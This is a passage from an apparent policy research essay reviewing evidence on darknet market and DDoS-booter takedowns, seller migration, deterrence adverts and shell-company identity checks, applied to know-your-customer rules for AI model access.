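Total trade can recover while a particular product becomes harder to get. *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability* (Broadhurst et al., 2021) tracked opioid listings on 12 large markets throughout 2019, when several closed. It found that closures, especially police seizures, reduced the availability of opioids, particularly fentanyl. Prices rose, and sellers moved to other markets or switched products. Most of these effects were short-lived.

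The price rise is at odds with what happened after Onymous. Fentanyl may have been easier to disrupt than drugs in general because fewer markets would carry it. Ladegaard mentions one market that banned it in 2016, citing recent deaths, and another where Dutch police banned it in 2017 while secretly running the site. If that is the reason, a Know-Your-Customer rule for AI might likewise have more effect on a dangerous service that few suppliers will provide than on ordinary access to a good model.

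Although opioid listings fell, darknet markets' total sales grew by 70 percent in 2019, to more than $790 million, according to Chainalysis (2020). ElBahrawy and colleagues, using the same company's data, had found that total volume declined from late 2018. But their data stop in July 2019 and cover a fixed list of 31 markets, so sales that moved to newer markets could look like a decline. Police who track only the markets they already know about could make the same mistake.

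### How large the trade is now

Darknet markets sold about $2.5 billion worth of goods in 2025, mostly drugs, according to an estimate in the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Drug supply>>Dark Web*. That is roughly three times Chainalysis's figure for 2019. Estimation methods have changed since then, and companies that trace cryptocurrency tend to find more sales as they identify more addresses, so the true growth may be smaller. Still, a decade of closures does not seem to have put the trade into decline.

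Growth has not been steady. Money flowing to darknet markets fell from over $3 billion in 2021 to around $2 billion in 2022, then rose to nearly $2.6 billion in 2025, according to newer Chainalysis figures that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC summarises in *Chainalysis Reports Highlights the Evolution of Illicit Activities in the Darknet Market*. In April 2022, German and American authorities closed Hydra, the Russian-language market that had dominated the trade. The timing is consistent with the closure causing the drop, though annual totals cannot prove it. Three years later, the trade was still below its 2021 level.

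The best information for 2026 is on drug listings, which show what sellers offer rather than what people buy. In *Trends in the availability and types of drugs sold on the internet*, Man, Sutherland and colleagues (2026) counted 26,462 listings in June 2025 and 55,785 in May 2026. These counts are not directly comparable because the researchers added seven markets to their monitoring during that period, and the estimated monthly growth of 2.8 percent was not statistically significant. Sixteen of the 19 markets they followed were still open at the end.

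### Trade outside the data

After a market closes, a customer may keep buying from the same dealer through a messaging app, and studies of markets would wrongly count those sales as having stopped. Nadini, Bracci and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*, looked for direct Bitcoin payments between users of the same market. Across 40 markets up to January 2021, these payments totalled $30 billion, compared with $3.8 billion that users sent to the markets themselves.

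Most of the $30 billion is probably not drug money. The researchers could not tell whether a payment was for a purchase, and two users of one market may have other reasons to send each other bitcoins. Payments between pairs with a lasting relationship came to $1.5 billion, including about $417 million between people who seem to have met through a market. After 33 closures, the lasting pairs carried on almost as before, while payments between other pairs stopped abruptly. Part of that contrast follows from the definition, since a pair counts as lasting because it keeps trading. But the contrast also suggests that a market's most committed customers may no longer need it by the time police close it.

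Privacy coins, which are cryptocurrencies that hide who paid whom and often how much, create another gap. Both of the large payment studies used only Bitcoin, so a market that switched to a privacy coin would appear to shrink even if its sales were constant. Chainalysis's annual crime totals also generally exclude conventional drug trafficking in which cryptocurrency is only the means of payment, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). A dealer who moved from the darknet to a chat group and still accepted cryptocurrency could therefore drop out of the totals while selling as much as before.

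Buyers can also return to street dealers. *Drugs on the Web, Crime in the Streets* (Zambiasi, 2022) compared daily crime in the United States just before and after unexpected market shutdowns. Drug-related street crime seemed to rise, but only for days or weeks. If it rose because buyers switched to local dealers, the initial fall in online sales overstates the fall in drug dealing, and part of the later online recovery is those buyers returning.

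Nobody can observe how the trade would have developed without the closures. Suppose sales are growing by 5 percent a month and a raid stops that growth for two months. Sales can pass their old level in the third month and still be about 10 percent below where they would have been. But closures can also attract customers. Ladegaard reports from earlier research that news coverage, which surges after a closure, brings in new buyers and sellers. A rebound may therefore include some customers who first learned of darknet markets from that coverage.

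### No effect, or a short one?

Some closures reduced the drug trade temporarily, though people who call enforcement futile often confuse a temporary effect with no effect. Sales fell for nine weeks after Onymous, even on markets that the police had not touched, and opioids became scarcer for a time in 2019. Some purchases in those periods presumably never happened. How long an effect lasted depends on the size of the closure and on what the researchers counted.

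| Closure | What fell | How long the fall lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onymous, 2014 | Sales on five large markets | About nine weeks, then a rebound | Décary-Hétu and Giommoni |
| Onymous, 2014 | Number of markets, from 19 to 12 | About six months | Ladegaard |
| 24 closures, 2013–2019 | Total Bitcoin trade | Median of three days until the trend turned up | ElBahrawy and colleagues |
| AlphaBay and Hansa, 2017 | Number of markets, from 26 to 17 | At least 11 months | Ladegaard |
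| Several markets, 2019 | Opioid availability | Mostly short-lived | Broadhurst and colleagues |
| Hydra, 2022 | Total annual revenue, from over $3 billion to about $2 billion | Still lower in 2025, though other causes are possible | MEXC |

Onymous and most smaller closures seem to have reduced drug trade only briefly. The effects of the largest closures are less clear. After police closed AlphaBay and Hansa in July 2017, the number of markets was no higher eleven months later, and Chainalysis recorded a small decline in total sales for 2018, before a jump in 2019. The drop after Hydra's closure was larger and lasted longer. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that people take longer to replace a supplier when it held a large share of the trade and the alternatives were small.

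## How do sellers rebuild elsewhere, and what damages buyers' trust?

A drug seller who loses a market can open an account on another one the same day. Convincing buyers that the new account belongs to the same person is harder, because the old ratings disappeared with the old market. Sellers have mostly solved this problem, which helps explain why the effects of closures are so brief. Researchers know less about what makes buyers stop trusting sellers, but a 2017 Dutch police operation and a laboratory experiment published in 2026 provide some evidence.

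### A reputation that survives the market

Many sellers use PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program that gives each user a public key to share and a linked key to keep secret. Only the secret key can produce the seller's digital signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. When a market closes, the seller posts a signed message on a forum naming the new account. Old customers check the signature against the public key they already have, so they can tell the seller from an impostor who has copied the seller's name and photographs.

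According to *Online Black-Markets*, after the FBI closed Silk Road in 2013, buyers used cryptographic keys to confirm that they had found the same sellers again, and the sellers kept their reputations. The method isn't specific to drugs, so a reseller of AI access who lost a website could keep its customers in the same way.

A signature proves only that the signer holds the secret key, so police who arrest a seller and seize the key can sign messages with it too.

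### Waiting to see where the big sellers go

Sellers who lose a market also tend to move to the same new one. Waldner and Moeller (2024), in *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, studied 83 Swedish sellers displaced by the closure of Flugsvamp 3.0, a market for drug shipments within Sweden. Its administrators shut it on 30 October 2021, citing unspecified security reasons, and Flugsvamp 4.0 opened three days later. The new site had the same name and language, but there were persistent rumours of fraud, and most of the sellers went to Archetyp, a market run from Germany.

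Sellers with more sales per day tended to arrive at Archetyp earlier. Waldner and Moeller explain that popular sellers lose more money by waiting, while less popular ones can first see what others do. Forum posts supported the idea that well-known sellers' choices encouraged others to follow. The correlation between sales and arrival time is weaker evidence, because the sales figures come from Archetyp itself, where early arrivals may have sold more simply by having more time to find customers.

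Police then closed Archetyp itself in June 2025, when it had about 3,200 sellers and more than 600,000 users. *Darknet Trading Platform 'Archetyp Market' Shut Down* (Riehle, 2025) puts its total trade at at least €250 million. Police arrested the administrator and seven others and seized assets worth €7.8 million.

In an analysis for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, Fares describes what Archetyp's users did next. The market had encouraged newcomers to post signed messages linking them to their profiles on earlier markets, so its sellers already knew how to prove who they were. Within hours they were doing so on forums and telling buyers where to find them. Within two days, fraudsters had launched fake versions of Archetyp, and others were impersonating well-known sellers to run refund scams. Many users moved to a market called Abacus, which struggled with the extra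 traffic and vanished within weeks, probably with its customers' money.

These observations come from public posts, so they show how quickly sellers regrouped but not how much they sold afterward. Fares argues that police should target the tools sellers use to regroup, including the forums. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* reports that two earlier closures hampered the flow of information: police shut DeepDotWeb, a leading information site, and Reddit closed its main forum on darknet markets. Archetyp's sellers still found somewhere to post within hours, so the damage to the information network does not seem to have lasted.

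### Well-worn routes between markets

The Swedish sellers might have been unusual, since they all came from one small national market. Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues (2022, *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*) looked for similar behaviour among people who sell stolen card numbers, forged documents and other such goods. They followed 979 seller names on 17 darknet markets for about 12 weeks. Partway through, on 11 January 2021, European police closed DarkMarket, one of the largest.

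The researchers drew a link from one market to another whenever a seller on the first began listing goods on the second, even if the seller stayed on the first. The 17 markets had 95 links in the month before the closure and 122 in the month after. Some of the increase may not be real, because the team's software copied only part of DarkMarket in the three weeks before it closed and so may have missed earlier links.

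Both before and after the closure, sellers tended to move along routes that others had used in the preceding month. In the team's statistical model, the coefficient for earlier movement was 0.67 before the closure and 0.34 after, where zero would mean that past routes did not predict later ones. Ouellet and colleagues had expected the closure to strengthen this tendency because nervous sellers would rely more on one another's choices. The estimate fell instead, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

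The team also invited 360 sellers to an interview and got one full interview and one partial one. One seller had "plenty of backup storefronts already active" and expected customers to find them. The other said that selling on a leading market had led almost every other market to waive its deposit for new sellers. Two accounts are too few to generalize from, but they fit the earlier finding that sellers with a second outlet lost little after Operation Onymous.

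Buyers and sellers together show much the same pattern. In the Bitcoin records that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied, people leaving a closed market favoured the largest surviving markets and those that already shared many users with the closed one. Police can use this to guess where people will go after a closure and be there before they arrive.

### Operation Bayonet

Dutch police did this in the summer of 2017. They had spent about a year investigating Hansa, a fairly small market, after a tip about the location of a server. After its administrators were arrested in Germany, the police secretly took over the site and kept it running. They also switched off the encryption of private messages, which let them read buyers' street addresses.

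In early July the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the leading market, which according to the US attorney general had more than 40,000 sellers and 200,000 buyers. The FBI did not announce its role, so users could not tell whether the closure was a raid or a theft by the administrators. Many moved to Hansa, where sales more than doubled in a week. The Dutch police closed Hansa on about 20 July and revealed that they had been running it for 27 days. The FBI admitted to closing AlphaBay the same day.

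Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied how the operation affected Dream Market, which then became the largest market. They had been copying its discussion forum daily since 2014. Before July, about 20 people joined the forum each day. Afterwards, more than 60 did, and on some days 180 did.

The 220 new members who joined as sellers in July and August are the most informative. Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked up each of them in a search engine that linked accounts on different markets if they shared a username or a PGP key. About half had come from AlphaBay, 2 percent from Hansa and 8 percent from both. The other 40 percent had no traceable past. (The paper's text gives 40 percent as AlphaBay's share, but its own chart, and its count of 131 sellers with a known history, fit 50.)

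The timing suggests the two closures had different effects. Sellers from AlphaBay arrived in large numbers straight after it closed, mostly under their old identities. From about 22 July, just after the Hansa announcement, hardly any more sellers arrived from Hansa, while the number with no known history kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of these were old sellers who had abandoned both their name and their key. They identified a handful who had tried this and failed, for instance by registering the new key with their old email address.

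A seller who starts again with no history loses the ratings and regular customers that the signed message is meant to protect. Van Wegberg and Verburgh compare this to a Michelin-starred restaurant that moves to another city and changes its name, website and phone number, so diners don't know to come even though the chef can still cook.

After an ordinary market closure, a PGP key is useful to a seller because it links them to their past. After Hansa, that link became dangerous because police might hold records of the seller's deals under the same key. The operation also made every surviving market a little suspect, because Hansa had looked normal for its last 27 days while police ran it. Users could no longer take a market's smooth operation as a sign that police were not in control.

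The evidence for a mass change of identity is suggestive but not conclusive. Some of the 89 sellers without a history must have been real beginners, and van Wegberg and Verburgh do not compare their share with the share of beginners among sellers who joined before July. Hansa's small share also partly reflects its small size. Among the 131 sellers with a known past, two-thirds, or about 86, had kept both their name and their key. That is almost as many as the 89 who might have started afresh, so the paper's claim that few sellers simply migrated is too strong.

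It is also unclear how long the fear lasted. The data end in September 2017, and van Wegberg and Verburgh warn that they may have seen only the first effects. Total trade returned to its earlier level within about a month, although the number of markets stayed low for most of the following year. By 2025, Archetyp's sellers were publicly linking themselves to their old accounts within hours of a police raid, which suggests they no longer expected the next market to be a trap. Police would probably have to repeat a trick like this now and then to keep sellers worried.

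### An experiment with unreliable sellers

When a real market closes, several things happen at once: sellers worry about arrest, fraudsters arrive, and newspapers report all of it. In *How to Disrupt a Market*, Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026) separated two possible causes of distrust by building small artificial markets and interfering with some of them.

They recruited 392 American online workers and put them into 56 markets, each with three sellers and four buyers. Everyone kept the same role and trading partners for 20 rounds. In each round a seller could make up to two items, of either regular or high quality, and could lie about quality and quantity. The first high-quality item cost 50 points to make and was worth 150 to a buyer, while the first regular one cost 10 and was worth 30. A second item cost twice as much to make. Buyers saw each seller's price, claims and past ratings,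 but learned what they had bought only after paying. They then rated the seller from 1 to 5.

A quarter of the markets ran without interference. In another quarter, each purchase had a 20 percent chance of never arriving, even if the seller was honest, and the buyer wasn't told why. In a third group, each rating had a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a different, random one. The last group had both problems. The table gives averages for the final ten rounds. "Efficiency" is the seven participants' combined earnings as a share of the most they could have earned if everyone had traded high-quality goods.

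| Interference | Efficiency | Points per seller per round | Items sold per round | Buyers who declined to buy | Largest seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 49.6 | 2.84 | 25% | 41% |
| False ratings | 35% | 38.5 | 2.59 | 34% | 47% |
| Failed deliveries | 9% | 18.4 | 2.33 | 40% | 59% |
| Both | 7% | 21.1 | 2.33 | 41% | 56% |

Failed deliveries reduced efficiency by 70 percent and sellers' earnings by 63 percent. False ratings had no statistically detectable effect on either. But with only 14 markets in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

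The 70 percent figure partly reflects the lost goods themselves. If a fifth of all goods vanish after sellers have paid to make them, participants cannot earn as much however well they behave. Gallo and colleagues recalculated the maximum possible earnings to allow for this, and efficiency was still 55 percent lower. That remaining loss is the better measure of how people reacted.

The number of items sold fell by only 18 percent, and this figure matters more to anyone who wants fewer drugs or stolen cards in circulation. About a fifth of the remaining purchases then failed to arrive, so buyers probably received about a third fewer goods than in the undisturbed markets, which is a substantial reduction but much less than 70 percent.

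Failed deliveries also helped the biggest sellers. A seller with one sale had a 20 percent chance of disappointing every customer in that round, compared with only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) for a seller with two sales, and one satisfied customer could make up for one angry one. Sellers whose deliveries had all failed found it harder to sell in the next round, but sellers with one failed delivery out of two did not. Gallo and colleagues point out that a dominant seller may become a more powerful criminal but is also easier for police to watch.

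### Why false ratings did so little

Buyers in the experiment had only three sellers to remember, so they could rely on their own experience and had little need for other people's opinions. In the undisturbed markets, 88 percent bought something when the seller they had used in the previous round had goods available, compared with 54 percent when that seller did not. The false ratings were also random, so they could raise a bad seller's rating as well as lower a good one's.

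A simulation of a larger market gave a different result. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) used records of 16,847 purchases from 169 sellers on Silk Road 3.1, a later market named after the original Silk Road, to estimate how buyers choose. They then simulated the market's growth with and without interference. Cutting every seller's positive ratings by 20 percent reduced purchases by about 13 percent, while removing the best-connected fifth of sellers had no clear effect. But when they averaged over mild and severe cuts to ratings, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

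The results are easier to reconcile if ratings matter mainly to buyers who do not yet have a regular seller. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites several earlier findings that support this. Its analysis of 10,465 purchases on Silk Road 3.1 found that good ratings and favourable written reviews raised prices more for non-prescription drugs than for prescription pills, which a buyer can often recognise from a photograph. Reputation therefore seems to matter more when buyers can't inspect the goods. That probably applies to AI resale too, because a customer can't easily tell which model wrote an answer.

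About 91 percent of the ratings that Holtkamp and colleagues collected were five out of five. When almost all ratings are this high, a few bad ones may stand out more than they did in the experiment. Police who want to damage sellers' reputations might therefore do better with targeted bad reviews than with random noise, though nobody seems to have tested this on a live market.

### From seven people to a real market

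The experiment is good evidence that unreliable delivery can damage trust when buyers cannot see its cause, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the damage would be on the darknet. Even the undisturbed markets reached only 29 percent of their potential, and their buyers lost an average of 12 points a round. Those buyers had little to lose if they stopped buying, whereas someone with a drug habit has strong reasons to try again.

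The participants also had nowhere else to buy, whereas a real buyer who stops trusting one seller can choose among hundreds or move to another market. *Ordinary people, criminals, addicts and recreational users* notes that the operators of real markets settle disputes over orders that never arrive. A buyer who expects a refund may tolerate a few lost parcels.

Real buyers also talk to each other. In the experiment, a buyer whose purchase disappeared could only blame the seller or bad luck. On a forum, a hundred customers who all lost parcels in the same week might work out that the police were responsible and forgive the sellers.

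*Ranking Trust Factors Affecting Risk Perception in Illicit Drug Purchase* provides one rough parallel outside the laboratory. It reports that darknet market growth stalled mainly because delivery problems during the Covid-19 lockdowns damaged trust between sellers and customers. This fits the experiment, but other changes could also explain the stall. Lockdowns closed nightclubs and changed people's incomes, and some trade moved to messaging apps, where buyers could deal with sellers they already knew.

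The trade's quick recovery from exit scams is consistent with the idea that failed deliveries damage trust. After an exit scam, a buyer can blame one market's administrators and move to another market, as after a police raid, and still have good reason to expect the next purchase to arrive. Repeated failures across many sellers would be harder to escape, because they would make buying less worthwhile in every market.

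### Making resold AI access unreliable

Police would struggle to intercept a fifth of all drug parcels, but an AI company is in a much stronger position because it can cut off the accounts that a relay uses. Gallo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank cancels stolen card numbers after a thief has sold them. A customer who pays a relay for a month and loses access after four days may not pay again.

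But pooling accounts protects a relay in the same way that a second sale protected the larger sellers in the experiment. If a relay has five accounts, each with an independent 20 percent chance of suspension on a given day, all five would fail together on about one day in 3,000. On most other days the relay could send its customers' requests through its working accounts, and the customers might notice at most a delay.

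The company could make the service unreliable only by finding the connected accounts and suspending them together, faster than the relay could replace them. Identity checks could make accounts easier to connect if they share a passport, a director or a business address. The checks could also slow replacement, because a relay that loses a verified account has to find another person willing to show their face and documents. How much this slows a relay down depends on how many such people are available and how much they charge.

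## Do casual customers give up when an illegal online service is shut?

Many drug buyers look for another seller because they have a habit, so darknet markets are a poor guide to people who might misuse an AI model on a whim. A closer match is the customers of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a server or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that booters cost a few dollars a month, or about $20 for unlimited use. The attacks usually last five to ten minutes and require hardly any technical skill. Some customers are teenagers who want to throw an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam, and many wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

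For the customer, misusing a model's API is much like using a booter. Both offer a cheap subscription and immediate results, and both let an unskilled person do something that used to take skill. Some large booters also sell attack capacity through an API to smaller sites, which resell it. The main difference is that a booter exists to sell attacks, so police can close it without cutting off many honest customers.

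Booters are also easier to study than drug markets, because researchers can count the attacks as well as the sales. In a reflection attack, a common type, the booter poses as the victim and sends small requests to badly configured machines, which send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoy machines that look exploitable and record each attempt to use them. If a customer switches to another booter, the decoys can still record the attack.

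### Back online within a day

On 14 December 2022, the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023, police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

Vu and colleagues had helped the police by testing and ranking booters every week, and they hosted the warning page that appeared at the seized addresses. They therefore had a stake in the operation, though their conclusions about it are not favorable. The page had logged 20.7 million requests by the end of July 2023. The team also used web traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, four datasets with more than 47 million attack records, and about 36,000 forum posts and chat messages.

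After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back under new addresses, with a median delay of 19 hours. The other 23 never returned. After the May seizures, all 11 came back, with a median delay of 42 hours.

Most customers of the booters seized in December stayed away from the replacement sites. The seized sites had together received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, while the replacements levelled off at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues describe this as a fall of 80 to 90 percent, but these rounded figures give a fall of at most 80 percent. Some of the lost visits had been to the 23 booters that never returned, so the average returning site may have lost less.

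A booter can return quickly because seizing its domain sends visitors to a police page but need not affect the software or machines that carry out the attacks. Some operators keep spare domains ready. After an FBI operation in 2018, one booter's new domain was among the world's million most popular sites within three days of the seizure, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020).

Customers had to find the new address, which most operators announced in a chat channel that a casual customer may never have joined. A leading directory of booters closed after the December seizures, and search engines listed fewer booters. Customers who did find the site often had to register again because the operator had erased the old records. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) points out that, in an earlier closure, people also lost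 any money left in their accounts and had to decide whether to trust a new service. A regular drug buyer may go to that trouble, but a fifteen-year-old annoyed about losing a game may have calmed down by then.

The visitor records fit this explanation. Of about 653,000 network addresses that reached the warning page, 75 percent had tried only one seized site, which suggests that most customers knew of just one booter. But the traffic figures cover only seized sites, their replacements and some police decoys, so a customer who moved to a brand-new booter, or to one the police had missed, would look the same as one who gave up.

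### The attacks recovered

Attack counts help fill that gap because they include attacks from booters whose visitors nobody was tracking. Vu and colleagues conclude that the December seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, for at most about six weeks. The table gives the figures from each dataset. The last column shows the coefficients from the team's statistical models, converted into percentages. The models allow for the time of year and the long-term trend.

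| Source of the count | Attacks a week before and after | Modelled fall, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy machines) | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% (3–62%) |
| AmpPot (a separate set of decoys) | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% (13–63%) |
| Netscout, a network security company (UDP attacks, which include reflection) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% (5–26%) |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% (5–20%) |

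All four datasets show a fall, but its size varies between them, and the uncertainty intervals for the decoy machines are very wide. Christmas may also explain part of the fall, because two of the four datasets recorded a significant drop in December 2021, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any dataset. The decoy data are too noisy to rule out a sizeable fall, but the booters' own totals are more precise, with an interval from a 9 percent fall to a 9 percent rise.

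The 2018 operation seized only 15 domains but seems to have worked for longer. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) estimates that it reduced attacks by about a third for ten weeks. The study that APNIC describes found no significant fall in the traffic reaching victims, but it covered only four months and may have missed a fall because attacks normally rise over Christmas. If the ten-week estimate is right, a likely reason is that police closed two of the three largest booters in 2018. In 2022 and 2023, the two largest booters survived both rounds and accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported. On the darknet too, the longest disruptions followed the closure of dominant markets.

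The two survivors did not absorb the closed sites' business, and the recovery came mainly from small new booters. Attacks returned to their old level, but visitor numbers at the returning sites did not. Some customers presumably moved to the new booters, but attacks can also recover without most customers because a few people order so many of them. Suppose a hundred teenagers each order one attack a month and a reseller orders a thousand. If every teenager gives up, attacks fall by only 9 percent, and a second busy reseller would more than make up for it. Vu and colleagues found that a seized site was still receiving hundreds of requests a day from one API key months later. They think the key probably belonged to a reseller who hadn't noticed the closure.

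### Who counts as committed?

Vu and colleagues suggest that the December seizures left a smaller and more committed group of users, because visits to the returned sites fell by 70 percent after the May seizures but recovered within two weeks. The recovery did not last, however. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same research group on Light Blue Touchpaper, visits to these sites were trivial by the end of September 2023. The committed users may have moved on again, or there may have been few of them.

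The split is clearer among the operators. About half gave up after the December seizures, and one wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable. Nine of the 11 booters seized in May belonged to operators who had already come back once, and all 11 returned. Operators who were easily scared off had probably left by then. If buyers behave the same way, the first barrier will remove many of them and later barriers of the same kind will remove few. ElBahrawy and colleagues' darknet data also suggest this, since users who quit after a market closed had traded far less than those who moved to another.

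Light Blue Touchpaper argues that it would be "a win" if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of something teenagers play with. Fewer teenagers would then get a criminal record or go on to worse offences. That is worthwhile even if the number of attacks stays the same, although victims would benefit less than the teenagers.

### Search adverts and fake booters

Police have also tried to discourage customers directly. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for a booter. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

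Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, using an index that set both at 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the British trend line had a slope of 3.2 and the American one 5.3. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, so attacks on British targets stopped growing. Growth resumed in August, about two months after the adverts ended.

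This is good evidence by the standards of the field, though it comes from one country over six months. The data give the victims' locations rather than the attackers', but online games tend to match players within a country, so attacker and victim are usually in the same one. A British court also sentenced a man over a well-known booter just before the adverts began, which seems to have reduced attacks on British targets for about three weeks. That effect was too short to explain six months of flat demand.

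The adverts stopped growth without causing a large fall, which makes sense if they mainly put off newcomers. Existing customers have little reason to search for a booter, so they would rarely see the adverts. This would also explain why the effect faded, since teenagers who have never seen the warning start looking for booters every month.

Later campaigns have had less clear results. Vu and colleagues report mixed, short-term effects from adverts in other European countries. *Interest in booter services and distributed denial of service attacks*, a study of two Dutch campaigns in 2021, found that the campaigns reached potential offenders to some extent, but this does not show that they changed anyone's mind. Britain repeated its adverts in 2020 (Krebs on Security, 2020), and the National Crime Agency (2024) still called them a crucial part of its work four years later.

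The agency also built fake booters that looked genuine and let people register, then showed them a warning. Police visited a few of those who registered. The main purpose was to make customers distrust every booter, whereas Dutch police had used Hansa to collect evidence. When the agency revealed the scheme in March 2023, it would not say how many sites it ran. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes its explanation that users "can't be sure who is actually behind them".

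The fake sites received 7,001 visits in the two months around the December seizures. Visits peaked at 1,234 on 30 December, and the sites were mostly inactive about a week later. Some forum users warned each other to stay away, and fewer claimed that booters were legal than had five years earlier. Nobody can say how many attacks the fake sites prevented, because they ran at the same time as the seizures.

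### The 2026 operations

Police have continued with both approaches. In April 2026, an international operation took down 53 domains and led to four arrests, according to *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026). Police obtained databases with more than three million user accounts and began warning the users they could identify. US authorities took down eight domains as part of the operation, bringing the American total to more than 100 in four years, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*.

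Europol now says the campaign has entered a "prevention phase". The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) describes search adverts aimed at young people, the removal of more than 100 web addresses from search results, and warnings on the blockchains that customers use to pay.

None of these announcements includes a measured effect on attacks, and no independent estimate seems to have appeared yet. In a later case, in September, US authorities seized a booter that had kept running for nearly four years after losing a domain in 2022. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports an estimate that it had more than 550,000 users, so many people evidently found it despite the earlier seizure.

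### Misusing AI on impulse

Some people who misuse AI probably resemble booter customers. A student might ask a model for a program to lock a classmate out of her accounts, but drop the idea if it took an evening to arrange. The booter evidence suggests that small obstacles can stop some of these people, particularly before they have found a service that works. After PayPal closed one booter's account, many of the booter's customers did not switch to paying in Bitcoin.

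An identity check at every major provider would leave people fewer easy alternatives than a seizure does. But it would be a weaker obstacle in another way, because the student may have verified her account months ago to get help with essays. She would then face no extra step when the impulse strikes, and the check could deter her only if she remembers that the company knows her name and thinks the company might act on that.

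An AI provider could often trace casual customers without checking their identity documents. Only 2.3 percent of visits to the seized booters came through a proxy or VPN that Vu and colleagues could detect, and none came through Tor, though more careful users may have avoided sites they knew the police had seized. For customers who don't hide, a passport would add little to the payment details and network address that a provider often already has. Warning them promptly that their request is illegal and that the account can be traced to them might deter as many people as a passport check, at far lower cost. No one has compared the two approaches for AI.

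Relays could also undo much of the benefit. If joining one takes five minutes and a few dollars, it is about as convenient as using a booter, and a casual user who doesn't want to show a passport can pay for a relay instead. An identity check would then deter impulsive misuse only to the extent that relays are hard to find, unreliable or frightening to use.

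## How well do identity checks work in banking, telephony and online accounts?

Identity checks have rarely kept determined people out, because someone who faces strict checks at one company can usually find another with lax ones. They have done more to help investigators afterwards. They can also raise the price of access, though sometimes only by a few cents. It helps to consider these benefits separately when judging a KYC rule for AI, since a check that turns nobody away may still help the police identify a suspect.

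### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account, which makes it useful for hiding money. International rules require firms that set up companies to identify the real owner. In 2010 and 2011, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether these firms obey, in an experiment called Global Shell Games. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they emailed firms in more than 170 countries to request a company and ask what it would cost and which identity documents the firm would need. The firms did not know they were taking part in a study.

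*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 firms. About 61 percent got no reply and 10.5 percent got a refusal. Roughly 10 percent led to a request for certified photo ID, and another 10 percent to a request for an ordinary copy. In the remaining 8.7 percent, or 22 percent of those that got a reply, the firm offered a company without asking for any identification.

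The team turned these rates into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer has to approach before one offers an untraceable company. The count was 11 worldwide, more than 25 in offshore tax havens, and about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, many of which had helped write the rules. American firms seldom answered, but 274 of the 660 that did reply did not ask for ID. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found that OECD firms were significantly less compliant than those in tax havens, probably because rich countries had pressed the havens to reform and neglected their own firms.

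The count favors the firms because it classes those that did not reply as compliant. But it may also wrongly class some firms as noncompliant, since a firm that offered by email to set up a company could still have asked for a passport before completing the paperwork.

### Did warning signs change the answers?

The experimenters varied the emails at random. Some customers came from a corrupt country and worked in government procurement. Others came from countries associated with terrorism and claimed to work for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Other emails mentioned the rules or offered extra money for confidentiality. The table's figures come from Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, which summarizes the experiment. FATF is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards.

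| Email | Non-US firms: company offered without ID | Non-US firms: no reply | US firms: company offered without ID | US firms: no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 8.7% | 44.9% | 11.1% | 72.6% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 53.6% | 10.1% | 78.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 82.2% |
| Mentions FATF's ID rule | 9.0% | 48.6% | 9.8% | 76.0% |
| Mentions legal penalties | 7.6% | 49.6% | not tested | not tested |
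| Mentions US tax enforcement | not tested | not tested | 7.6% | 79.9% |
| Offers to pay extra | 6.0% | 49.9% | not tested | not tested |

The hint of terrorism cut offers of an untraceable company by more than a third outside the United States and by almost half inside it, mostly because more firms did not reply. Firms did not ask for more documents, and outside the United States the share demanding certified ID fell from 18.9 to 15.3 percent. Of the firms there that replied to the apparent terrorist, 13 percent asked for no identification, compared with 16 percent for the ordinary customer.

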